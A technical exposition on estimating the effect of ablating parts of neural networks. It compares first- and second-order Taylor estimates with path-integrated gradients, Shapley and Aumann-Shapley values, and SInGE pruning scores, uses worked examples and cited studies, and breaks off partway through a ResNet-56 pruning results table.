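# Path-integrated gradients, direct loss measurement and stochastic masking as alternatives to Taylor estimates of ablation effects

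## Ablation effects and why Taylor estimates miss them

Ablation means removing part of a neural network to find out what that part contributes. Removing a part means replacing its weights or activations with values that don't perform its function, most simply zero. Engineers use ablation in pruning to find which weights or whole neurons they can delete, making the network smaller, with little harm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use it as a causal test, in which a large change in the output shows that the removed part was contributing to it.

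Testing every part this way takes one run of the network per part, and a large network can have billions of parts. Both fields have therefore relied on the Taylor estimate, which predicts the result using only the derivatives of the intact network. It takes little compute and is often accurate, but it can miss an effect entirely. Three alternatives were developed for this reason: summing gradients along the path from the intact network to the ablated one, measuring the loss at points in between, and training with random partial ablations.

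### Weights, losses and masks

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. The loss L is a single number that measures how bad the output is, usually averaged over many examples.

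The gradient of the loss L is a list of slopes, one per weight. Its entry gᵢ = ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which L changes as wᵢ changes and the other weights stay fixed. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which gᵢ changes as wⱼ changes. The diagonal entries give the curvature for each weight, and the off-diagonal entries give the interactions between weights.

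A mask m is a number that multiplies a part of the network. Setting m = 1 leaves the part intact, m = 0 removes it, and values in between weaken it. One mask can cover a single weight, a neuron or something larger. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky gave every unit of a network such a coefficient in *Skeletonization*. They kept it at 1 and included it only so that they could differentiate with respect to it.

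With masks, the ablation effect of a set S of parts is an exact difference:

Δ(S) = L(masks in S at 0, all others at 1) − L(all masks at 1)

A positive value means that removal increases the loss. The value can also be negative. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) note that removing some neurons lowers the loss, so they score parts by the square of the difference.

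This definition is exact, but evaluating it takes a lot of computation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each would need its own run. Evaluating sets of parts takes even more runs. Molchanov and colleagues searched every combination of filters in one layer of a small image classifier, but the layer had only 16 filters, and choosing eight of them already gives 12,870 different networks.

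### The estimate

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. Here the point is the intact network, where every mask equals 1, and the step lowers each mask in S by 1. To first order the predicted effect is

Δ₁(S) = − Σᵢ ∂L/∂mᵢ, for i in S

and the second-order estimate adds the curvature:

Δ₂(S) = Δ₁(S) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂²L/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ, for i and j in S

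All of these derivatives belong to the intact network. The chain rule turns them into derivatives with respect to the weights. Only the product uᵢ = mᵢwᵢ enters the computation, and a small change in mᵢ changes that product by wᵢ times as much. So, at m = 1,

∂L/∂mᵢ = wᵢ · ∂L/∂uᵢ = wᵢgᵢ

which is the weight times the weight's gradient. The same step taken twice gives ∂²L/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ = wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ. For a single weight the second-order estimate is therefore −wg + ½w²H, the form that Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, also give. If one mask covers a group of weights, its derivative is the sum of wᵢgᵢ over the group.

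For example, suppose a network has one weight w = 3 and outputs wx for the input x = 1, with loss (wx − 2.5)². Removing the weight raises the loss from 0.25 to 6.25, so the true effect is 6. The gradient is 2 · (3 − 2.5) = 1, so the first-order estimate is −3, which wrongly predicts an improvement. The sign is wrong because the weight is slightly too large, so shrinking it a little would lower the loss even though removing it raises the loss. The Hessian is 2, so the curvature term adds ½ · 9 · 2 = 9 and brings the second-order estimate to 6, which is exact only because this loss is quadratic in w.

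Expanding in the mask instead of the weight does not make the estimate more accurate, because an expansion in the weights with the step −wᵢ gives the same numbers. The mask makes the intended step from 1 to 0 explicit, but the step is just as large. *Prospect Pruning* (Alizadeh, Tailor et al., 2022) nevertheless describes the mask in SNIP, an earlier pruning method, as a way to approximate removal better than an expansion for small additive changes to the weights.

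### Why the estimate is cheap

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradient. After an ordinary run of the network (a forward pass), it applies the chain rule from the loss back to the weights, which gives the slope for every weight in one backward pass. Multiplying each slope by its weight then gives a first-order score for every part, however many there are.

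Taylor estimates save computation for activations too. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation a with its value a′ on another input, run the model again and measure the effect. Attribution patching is the first-order Taylor estimate of that effect, (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a. If a mask m turns the activation into ma + (1 − m)a′, the estimate equals −∂L/∂m. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scores every connection between a model's components this way with two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass.

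Curvature takes more computation than the gradient. The full Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, about 6.5 million for the 2,600-parameter digit recogniser that Le Cun, Denker and Solla set out to prune in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They kept only the diagonal, which takes roughly as much computation as a gradient. Another option is to multiply the Hessian by a chosen direction, which doesn't require writing out the full matrix. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use such products to add the second-order term to attribution patching. However, each component has its own direction of change and needs its own product, so a single pass is no longer enough for all components.

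Taylor estimates often do well. On image classifiers trained on ImageNet, Molchanov and colleagues found a rank correlation above 93% between their Taylor scores and a reliable estimate of true importance. Persand and colleagues compared 396 pruning signals and found that those that use gradients usually beat those that use only the size of the weights. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scaled the internal state of one token at one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B towards zero, and the median drop in the log-likelihood of the answer stayed within about 10% of the first-order prediction. That median covers the more influential states in eight worked maths problems, so the errors at individual positions could still be large, and the test scaled only one state at a time.

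### Where the prediction breaks down

A Taylor estimate is local, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as a full removal. *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on classifiers with missing inputs, bounds the first-order error by half the largest curvature between the original value and its replacement, times the squared distance between them. Removing k parts moves the masks a distance of √k, so even with a fixed limit on the curvature, the error bound grows in proportion to k.

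Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, make the same point about weights. A linear model of the loss neglects terms on the order of the step size squared, and a quadratic model neglects terms on the order of the step size cubed. Laurent and colleagues call both models "extremely likely to be wrong" when the step is large. Their main remedy was to prune in up to 140 small rounds, recomputing the estimate before each, which drastically reduced the change in the loss.

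In Le Cun and colleagues' digit recogniser, the predicted loss agreed well with the actual loss until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30% of the total, after which the two diverged. They gave two reasons. The parameter interactions they had ignored by dropping the off-diagonal Hessian entries matter more as deletions accumulate, and the terms beyond the quadratic matter more once larger weights are deleted.

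Adding a second-order term usually makes a Taylor estimate more accurate, but it can increase the error when the replacement activation is far from the original. Zhang and Wang tested fourteen pairs of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the first-order error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The second-order term lowered the error in thirteen pairs. In the other, Pythia-410M on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the replacement lay outside the region where a quadratic fits. Zhang and Wang also found that most of the relevant curvature arises downstream of the replaced activation. Curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature at the component and almost uncorrelated with it, so the shape of the nearest activation function is a poor predictor of whether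 an estimate is reliable.

Saturation causes larger errors. A saturated unit is on the flat part of its response, so small changes to its input have almost no effect, though removing the input would have a large one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with a drop of 1 − e⁻⁵, about 0.993, and a local slope of 5e⁻⁵, about 0.034. The function f(m) = 1 − e^(−5m) has both properties. The first-order estimate of the effect of removal is therefore almost thirty times too small. Adding more Taylor terms helps, but slowly. Two terms give 0.118, and the sum first exceeds 0.9 at the eighth term.

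Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens it has read. The attention weights come from a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, a small change in the scores barely changes it. In Pythia-12B, attribution patching ranked many of the vectors that produce those scores far too low. *EAP-GP* (2025), a paper on finding circuits with gradients, describes such vanishing slopes as the zero-gradient problem.

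Taylor estimates can also miss an effect outside flat regions, when a part's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Kramár and colleagues point out that a small relative error in either effect can then make the estimate orders of magnitude too small.

### Losses that measure distance from the intact model

Interpretability researchers often want to know whether the ablated model still behaves like the intact one, rather than whether its answer is correct. The natural loss for this is a distance D between the two models' outputs, such as the squared difference or the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) train with a loss of this type in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method splits weight matrices into simple pieces and masks the pieces at random. They dropped the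 gradient scores used by its predecessor, partly because such scores often approximate causal importance poorly.

A distance of this kind is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so D is at its minimum for the intact model. Its gradient there is zero, which makes the first-order estimate exactly zero for every part on every input, whatever the part does. Syed and colleagues list this as a limitation of attribution patching and avoid it by measuring task performance instead of KL divergence.

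Ordinary training losses have a milder form of the problem than distances from the intact output, whose gradient is zero on every example before ablation. At convergence, the gradient of a training loss averages to zero over the training data, so Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first-order term and relied on curvature alone. But individual examples still have gradients at that point, and Laurent and colleagues observe that many networks are not trained to convergence.

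Mozer and Smolensky found a similar problem. They trained a small network on a rule with one exception. One hidden unit handled the rule, which covered fifteen cases, and another handled the exception, which covered one. With absolute error as the loss, the derivative gave importance scores of 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked as more important. The network had learned the fifteen cases almost perfectly, and the slope of the squared error shrinks as the error does.

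The second-order term does remain at the minimum. For a squared distance, it equals the square of the first-order change in the output, so it also vanishes if the output's gradients are zero there.

### A two-part example

Both problems occur together in a network with two parts and the output

f = min(1, m₁ + m₂)

with the loss D = (f − 1)², the squared distance from the intact output of 1. Either part can supply the whole output without the other. The example adapts a small network from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, who used inputs where masks stand here.

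| Parts removed | m₁ | m₂ | Output f | True effect on D | Taylor estimate, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Part 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the intact network, m₁ + m₂ = 2, well above the threshold of 1, so small changes to the masks leave f at 1 and D at 0. Because D is constant around that point, all its derivatives are zero, and so are the Taylor estimates of every order. Adding terms, which eventually made the estimate for 1 − e^(−5m) accurate, does not help here. Changing the loss does not help either, because f itself is constant around the intact point.

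The estimate is correct for each part alone. Measuring the two single ablations exactly would give the same two zeros, and adding them would again predict no effect for the pair. An engineer who acted on those scores could delete both parts and lose the entire output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires that parts counted as unnecessary on an input be removable in any combination, wholly or partially, without damage to the output. Under that requirement, the two parts here cannot both count as unnecessary.

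A useful replacement for the Taylor estimate has to detect the missing 1 in the last row of the table. We also need to know how many runs of the network it takes, how accurate it is when the change is large, both in this network and in real ones, and what it assumes about the baseline, which is the value that replaces the removed part. The example uses a baseline of zero, but using the part's mean or its value on another input could give a different effect.

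## Integrating gradients from intact to ablated weights

In the two-part network, the gradient is zero at the intact masks and stays zero until both masks fall below 0.5, when their sum drops below the threshold of 1 and the loss begins to rise. Summing the gradient over the whole ablation path therefore captures the effect that Taylor estimates of every order miss.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) brought this idea to deep learning under the name integrated gradients. The method measures how much each feature of an input, such as a pixel of an image, accounts for a prediction, so its path runs from a blank input to the real one. The same calculus works for a path through masks or weights. Later methods apply it inside the network, including SInGE for pruning and EAP-IG for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a given task.

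### The ablation effect as an integral

Give every mask in the set S the same value m, keep all other masks at 1, and call the loss of the resulting network L(m). The ablation path runs from m = 1, the intact network, to m = 0, where all of S is gone. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in a function between two points equals the integral of its slope between them, so

Δ(S) = L(0) − L(1) = −∫₀¹ (dL/dm) dm

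The minus sign is there because the path runs from 1 to 0. The slope dL/dm is a directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes when all the masks in S move together. The equation does not require the change to be small.

In the earlier example with a single weight w = 3, the loss along the path is (3m − 2.5)² and its slope is 18m − 15. Integrating the slope from m = 0 to m = 1 gives −6, so ablating the weight raises the loss by 6, whereas the first-order estimate was −3. For the earlier saturated function 1 − e^(−5m), the integral also gives the full drop of 0.993.

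The slope has to exist at almost every point of the path. Networks built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, have kinks where the slope doesn't exist, but a path normally crosses these at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. A path can also run along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs rising together from 0 to 1. The inputs are tied at every point, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on the path. Two redundant parts whose outputs a network combines by taking the maximum would cause the same problem. Their total effect would still be well defined, but its division between the parts would depend on how the differentiation software handles ties.

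### One score per part

By the chain rule, the directional derivative is the sum of the partial derivatives for the masks in S. The integral therefore splits into one score per part:

Aᵢ = −∫₀¹ (∂L/∂mᵢ) dm = −wᵢ ∫₀¹ gᵢ(m) dm

Here gᵢ(m) is the gradient for weight i in the partly ablated network. If the part's replacement is a value w′ᵢ instead of zero, the factor wᵢ becomes wᵢ − w′ᵢ. Completeness follows in one line, because adding the scores puts the directional derivative back together:

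Σᵢ Aᵢ = −∫₀¹ Σᵢ (∂L/∂mᵢ) dm = −∫₀¹ (dL/dm) dm = Δ(S)

When S contains a single part, that part's score is the ablation effect. Comparing the loss at the ablated weights with the intact loss gives this number exactly and takes one forward pass, while numerical integration takes many passes and only approximates it. The total effect of a joint removal also takes one forward pass to measure. The integral is useful because it divides that total among the parts, of which a large network may have millions.

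In the two-part example, the derivative ∂D/∂m₁ is 2(f − 1), which equals 4m − 2 below m = 0.5 and 0 above it. Its integral from m = 0 to m = 1 is −0.5, so each part gets a score of 0.5 for ablation, which runs from 1 to 0. The two scores add up to 1, the joint effect that the Taylor estimates missed. But removing either part alone leaves D at 0, so the scores don't predict the effect of removing a single part. They are shares of the effect of removing both parts together along one shared path.

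If the loss is exactly quadratic in the masks, removing part i alone changes the loss by −wᵢgᵢ + ½wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, with the derivatives g and H taken at the intact weights. Part i's share of the loss change from removing the whole set S is −wᵢgᵢ + ½ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ, where j runs over all of S. This share equals the effect of removing part i alone plus half of each interaction between part i and the other removed parts.

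*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) discusses the loss w₁²w₂² around its minimum at zero, where the weights affect the loss only through their interaction. Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, while changing both to a value a raises it to a⁴. The second derivatives at the minimum are all zero, so a second-order estimate of this increase is zero. Integrating the gradient along the straight path from (0, 0) to (a, a) assigns a⁴/2 to each weight.

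### Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint effect among its contributors. Here, a part's Shapley value is the increase in loss from removing it, averaged over every order in which the parts can be removed one at a time. In the two-part example, the first removal adds 0 to the loss and the second adds 1. Each part is removed second in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5, the same as its path-integrated score.

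The two methods do not always agree, because path-integrated gradients compute a different quantity, the Aumann-Shapley value. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) describes it as an extension of the Shapley value to infinite games in which each player's contribution is negligible. It is as if every part were cut into many thin slices and the slices were removed in random order. At any moment, roughly the same fraction of each part has been removed, so the network stays close to the straight path on which all masks are equal.

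The table compares the methods on five networks whose output is a function of two masks. The entries are drops in the output. The third network adapts an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, and the fourth adapts one from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn.

| Output | Part 1 removed alone | Part 2 removed alone | Both removed | Path-integrated shares | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, m₁ + m₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
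| m₁m₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(m₁, 3m₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| m₁¹⁰⁰m₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.7m₁ + 0.3m₂ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

In the first row either part alone can produce the full output, and in the second row both are necessary, yet the shares are identical. The third row is worse for pruning. On the straight path m₁ is always smaller than 3m₂, so the output depends only on m₁ and part 2 gets a score of zero. Pruning the lowest-scoring part first would therefore remove part 2, even though removing it alone destroys the output.

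Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers in the third row "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the path-integrated answer in the fourth row because the first factor appears in the product a hundred times and the second only once. That reasoning suits dividing credit but doesn't help predict the effect of removing a single factor, since removing either one does equal harm in that row. Only the linear network in the last row has no interactions, so its solo effects, shares and Shapley values coincide.

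Shapley values also take far more computation. With n parts, there are n! orders and 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, so researchers have to sample. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even a single order takes n runs of the network, or 10,000 runs for a 100-by-100-pixel image.

### Numerical integration and cost

A computer approximates the integral with a sum, averaging the gradient at k points on the path and multiplying the average by the weights. This requires k forward and k backward passes per batch of data, however many parts S contains.

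Where the points lie makes a large difference when k is small. The true sum of the scores in the two-part example is 1. These are the estimates along m₁ = m₂ = m:

| Rule | Values of m | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, one step | 0.5 | 0 |
| Midpoint, three steps | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | 0.889 |
| Midpoint, five steps | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Five steps, including the intact end | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.64 |
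| Five steps, including the ablated end | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.44 |

The midpoint rule divides the path into equal steps and takes the gradient in the middle of each. With one step, it takes the gradient only at m = 0.5, where the gradient reaches zero, so it misses the effect completely. With an odd number k of steps, its error here is 1/k². With an even number, it is exact because the kink falls on the boundary between two steps and the gradient is linear on either side.

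The sums that include one endpoint converge much more slowly than the midpoint rule. With the intact end included, the sum needs 50 steps to reach 0.96, which the midpoint rule reaches with five. If the loss measures distance from the intact output, the pass at m = 1 also adds nothing, because the gradient there is always zero. Published formulas use both kinds of sum. Sundararajan and colleagues include the original input, which corresponds to the intact end. *Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the weights of an image-restoration network and includes the baseline end. It uses 50 steps, which would give 1.04 in the two-part example.

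Real networks often need more than five steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to bring the approximation within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the difference between the two endpoint outputs, and adding steps if they don't. This check takes only two forward passes, but it cannot detect errors in individual scores that cancel in the sum.

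*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a general scheme that measures how much the output changes over each step and divides that change among the features. The weights for this division come from the gradient, for example in proportion to its squared entries. Because they sum to 1, the attributions add up to the exact total change even with very coarse steps. However, the division still depends on gradients at a few points, and if every entry of the gradient is zero at one of them, there is no basis for dividing the change there.

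Whether the method saves computation depends on which effects a researcher wants to measure. Each set S has its own path, so finding n solo effects would take n separate integrals, while direct ablation takes n forward passes. Commenters on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients, compared the two methods for connections between two layers of d features each. For a single connection, ablation takes less computation. For all d² connections, ablation takes d² forward passes, while integrated gradients with k steps take about dk forward and backward passes, because each feature in the later layer needs its own gradient. With 1,000 features per layer and 50 steps, ablation takes a million forward passes and integrated gradients take about 50,000 pairs of forward and backward passes.

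### Choosing the path

Completeness does not depend on the path being straight. If each mask follows its own curve mᵢ(t), with t running from 0 at the intact end to 1 at the ablated end, the scores

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂L/∂mᵢ)(dmᵢ/dt) dt

still add up to Δ(S), since the chain rule works for any smooth curve. The shares do depend on the path. Removing part 1 completely before touching part 2 gives scores of 0 and 1 in the two-part example, and the opposite order gives 1 and 0.

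Even a "straight line" is ambiguous, because a line that is straight in one set of variables can be curved in another. For example, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition masks rank-one matrices, each the product uvᵀ of a column u and a row vᵀ. Multiplying the whole matrix by a mask m gives m·uvᵀ, while multiplying both factors by m gives (mu)(mv)ᵀ = m²uvᵀ. Both paths run from the full matrix at m = 1 to zero at m = 0, but at m = 0.5 the first has 0.5 of its full strength and the second has 0.25.

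If every removed part has a mask on both factors, the weights pass through the same values as before, but at a different speed. Each matrix's exact share stays the same, and its two factors split that share equally. The numerical error can change because evenly spaced masks now sample different points. If some parts have one mask and others have two, the shares themselves change. In the two-part example, giving part 1 strength m and part 2 strength m² bends the path and changes the scores from 0.5 each to 0.70 and 0.30, although the network and the total effect are unchanged.

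Paths curve in a similar way when masked parts feed into one another. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) defines partial interventions in which a masked activation is a mixture of its replacement and the value the network computes from inputs that may themselves be masked. With two linear parts in a row and a replacement of zero, the second activation is m² times its intact value. The effect grows with depth. Scaling every weight of a ten-layer ReLU network without biases by m multiplies its output by m¹⁰, so halfway along the path the output is about 0.1% of its intact size. Nearly all the change in output then happens near the intact end, and evenly spaced points use many passes where the output barely changes.

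Straight paths can also add noise to the scores. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows an image classifier whose output barely changes over the last 70% of the path from a black image to the input, while the gradients remain large. The contributions of different pixels cancel in the total but can still accumulate in individual pixels' scores. The paper's remedy, a path that adapts to the model, keeps completeness but makes scores harder to compare between networks, since each network has its own path.

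*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives each point on the path a weight and shows that the scores then add up to a weighted integral of the slope, which generally differs from the true effect. Arora and colleagues connect such weighted scores to mask learning, in which training finds the masks. When their method starts from equal scores, its first training step produces, on average, integrated gradients that are centred and weighted by how often training draws each overall level of masking.

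### The argument from axioms

Since the shares depend on the path, choosing the straight line needs a justification. Sundararajan and colleagues justified it with axioms, properties that any reasonable score should have. Besides completeness, they asked that two networks computing the same function get the same scores, that a variable the function does not depend on get zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their scores. They cited Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on sharing the costs of a project to conclude that only path methods satisfy all four. They added symmetry, which requires interchangeable variables with equal values to get equal scores, and argued that the straight line is the only path that satisfies it.

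Apollo Research's post replaces symmetry with coordinate independence. The neurons of a hidden layer are not always a natural set of axes, and an analyst can describe the same activations in rotated coordinates. If one axis points along the activation vector, all the other coordinates are zero, so the coordinate along that axis should get the whole score.

The function x₁r², where x₁ is the position along the activation vector and r is the distance from it, shows why this requirement favours the straight line. The straight path keeps r at zero. On a path that strays, the scores of the other coordinates add up to −∫ r² dx₁. If the path never moves backwards along the vector, this sum is negative for every detour, so averaging several detours can't cancel it. The requirement has to mean that the path stays the same when the axes rotate. Otherwise a method could pass trivially by choosing a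 new path in the rotated coordinates on which the zero coordinates never move.

The argument that only path methods satisfy the four axioms has a gap. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that Friedman's theorem assumes costs that never fall as demand rises and shares that are never negative. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Methods that use paths that double back also meet the four axioms, so the uniqueness claim is false as stated. The paper repairs it by adding an axiom that no score may be negative when the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. The remaining methods are averages over monotone paths, on which each variable only ever moves towards its final value.

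Symmetry alone does not narrow these down to the straight line. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that averages of several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also be symmetric, an exception Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives counterexamples that use single paths. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, these paths follow the straight line when the symmetric variables have equal values and depart from it otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude them by requiring scores to stay the same when a variable changes units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

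Ablation with masks already closes that loophole. Every mask starts at 1 and ends at 0, so the straight line is the only single monotone path that treats interchangeable parts alike. Coordinate independence is a less natural requirement here, because each mask belongs to a particular part and rotating two masks into each other does not correspond to removing anything. It also doesn't settle whether to mask a rank-one matrix once or to mask both its factors. Masking both factors by m scales the matrix by m², which is not a rotation of the single mask, so the axioms can justify a straight line only after someone has chosen the variables.

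Completeness is disputed. One commenter on Apollo Research's post rejected it, arguing that no sensible method can achieve it, while a reply defended it as a way to keep scores normalised. The two-part example gives the commenter some support, since any complete method must distribute a total of 1 between two parts that are each harmless to remove. Arora and colleagues cite a related theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that several sets of axioms each single out integrated gradients, but they still think it unlikely that there is one best attribution method.

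### Use in hidden layers and weights

The Local Interaction Basis applies the coordinate argument to hidden layers. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, first change the coordinates of each layer, dropping directions that hardly vary or do not affect the next layer. They then measure how strongly each feature j in one layer influences each feature i in the next:

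Aᵢⱼ = fⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ) dα, with the derivative taken at z = αf

Here f is the vector of activations in the earlier layer, F is the function that computes the next layer, and the baseline is zero. The scores are combined across inputs by taking their root mean square, because positive and negative values would cancel in a plain average. The combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

In practice they skip the integral. They treat biases as extra activations, so scaling a layer's activations by α scales the output of a following ReLU by α. The gradient is therefore the same at every point of the path, so one evaluation at α = 1 is enough. They use the same shortcut for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, where it is an approximation. The path-integrated score then reduces to the activation times its gradient, which equals the magnitude of the first-order Taylor estimate for setting that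 activation to zero.

The method found sparser interactions than a standard choice of coordinates in a small image classifier, and it helped to interpret a network trained on modular addition. It brought no substantial improvement on two language models, GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M. These experiments test the whole procedure, including the change of coordinates, so they provide little evidence about whether integrating gradients helps.

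Feng and colleagues tested path-integrated scores on the weights themselves. Their path runs between a baseline network, trained only to reproduce its input, and a network trained to remove a defect such as haze. They sum the absolute scores within each filter, which gives up completeness, and select the 2% to 3% of filters with the highest totals. Resetting these filters to the baseline lowered image quality on haze removal from 27.52 to 15.48 decibels, about the level of the untreated hazy image. Resetting the same number of random filters lowered it to 18.74. The contrast was clearer when only 0.1% of filters were reset, with quality falling to 23.15 for the selected filters and 26.95 for random ones. These results support the selection as a group, but they do not show that the integration was necessary, because the test did not include a comparison with ordinary gradient scores.

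In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez propose integrating over inputs and parameters jointly. They argue that earlier neuron scores, which integrate only over inputs, ignore how the model behaves at other parameter values. Their method draws inputs from the training set and parameter values from a ball around the trained ones, then averages the gradient over all combinations. In pruning tests on two image classifiers, ranking parameters by this average identified important ones better than random choice. By restricting the inputs to one class, they could also prune a network until it no longer recognised that class, while its overall F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, stayed around 0.60.

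This joint integral covers a region around the trained network instead of a path to an ablated one, so its scores do not add up to the effect of any removal. The radius of the ball also matters. A related measure, which tracks how consistent the gradient's direction is, picked out important parameters when the radius was large and unimportant ones when it was small.

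## How path-integrated scores perform in pruning and circuit finding

Path-integrated scores take several times as much computation as ordinary gradient scores, so they are worth using only if they do better on real tasks. Researchers have compared the two in pruning, which uses the scores to choose which neurons to delete, and in circuit finding, which uses them to choose which connections in a language model to keep.

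### SInGE and gradient norms

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, applied integrated gradients to the pruning of image classifiers. They take the weight vector w of one neuron and multiply it repeatedly by a factor r slightly below 1, so that after s steps the neuron's weights are rˢw. At each step they compute the length, or norm, of the weights and of the gradient with respect to them. The neuron's score is the sum of the products:

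C = Σₛ ‖rˢw‖ · ‖∇F(rˢw)‖

Here F is the function the network computes. A variant sums only the gradient norms. Under either criterion, the neuron with the lowest total is pruned first.

Each step removes the same fraction of what is left, so the points get closer together near zero. With r = 0.95, the value Yvinec and colleagues chose for small images, the neuron's weights shrink to a tenth of their original size after 45 steps and a hundredth after 90. If the intact neuron is at 1, the gap after point s is (1 − r)rˢ, so (1 − r)C approximates ‖w‖ ∫₀¹ ‖∇F(mw)‖ dm. The variant without the weight norm doesn't correct for the uneven spacing, so it approximates a multiple of the integral of ‖∇F(mw)‖/m, which gives extra weight to gradients close to full removal.

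A norm is never negative, so a stretch of the path where shrinking the neuron helps adds to the score just as much as a stretch where it hurts. The scores therefore lose their signs, and with them completeness. They do still give an upper bound. For any single-number function L, such as the loss, the effect of removing the neuron satisfies

|Δ| = |∫₀¹ w·∇L(mw) dm| ≤ ∫₀¹ |w·∇L(mw)| dm ≤ ‖w‖ ∫₀¹ ‖∇L(mw)‖ dm

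The first inequality holds because absolute values stop rises and falls from cancelling. The second is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality (the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths). In the earlier example of a single weight w = 3, the loss falls by 0.25 as the weight shrinks and then rises by 6.25, so the bound is 6.5 and the true effect is 6.

Apart from numerical error, a neuron with a low integral can't have a large effect, though one with a high integral may still have a small effect. This suits pruning, which removes the neurons with low scores. The gradient at the intact weights gives no such guarantee, because it can start small and grow as the neuron is ablated.

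Yvinec and colleagues show this happening in ResNet-56, an image classifier with 852,000 parameters. They plotted the gradient norms of five random neurons in each of two layers as the weights shrank to zero. Several started low and rose steeply, so an ordinary gradient score would have marked those neurons for early deletion. The plots cover only ten neurons, so they don't show how common the problem is.

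The score misses redundancy because each path shrinks only one neuron. In the two-part network, shrinking either part alone never changes the output, so both parts score zero. But SInGE deletes one neuron at a time and recomputes the scores of the rest of the layer after each deletion. Once part 1 is gone, the output falls as m₂ falls, so part 2 gets a high score. Recomputing the scores protects part 2, and would also do so if the scores were exact ablation effects.

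### The ResNet-56 test

Yvinec and colleagues compared their criteria with simpler ones on ResNet-56 and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, which they label as measured without fine-tuning (further training to recover accuracy after pruning). The unpruned network scores 93.46, and random guessing would score 10.

| Criterion | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
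|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 42.35 | 19.13 | 10.00 |
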